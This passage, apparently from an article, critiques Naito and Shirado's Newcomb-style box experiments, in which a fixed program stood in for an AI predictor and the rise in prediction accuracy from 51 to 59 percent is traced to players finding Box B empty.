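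The game always used a fixed prediction, not one made by an AI, so the experiments can't show how people respond to a predictor that works. Players never saw a round's prediction before choosing, although those in the fourth study played five rounds and saw the previous predictions. In that study, the accuracy of the "predictions" rose from 51 to 59 percent because more people took both boxes when the program always predicted that they would. Naito and Shirado compare this to a self-fulfilling prophecy. But these players also found Box B empty every time, and anyone who took it alone earned nothing, so they had a good reason to switch even if they ignored the AI.
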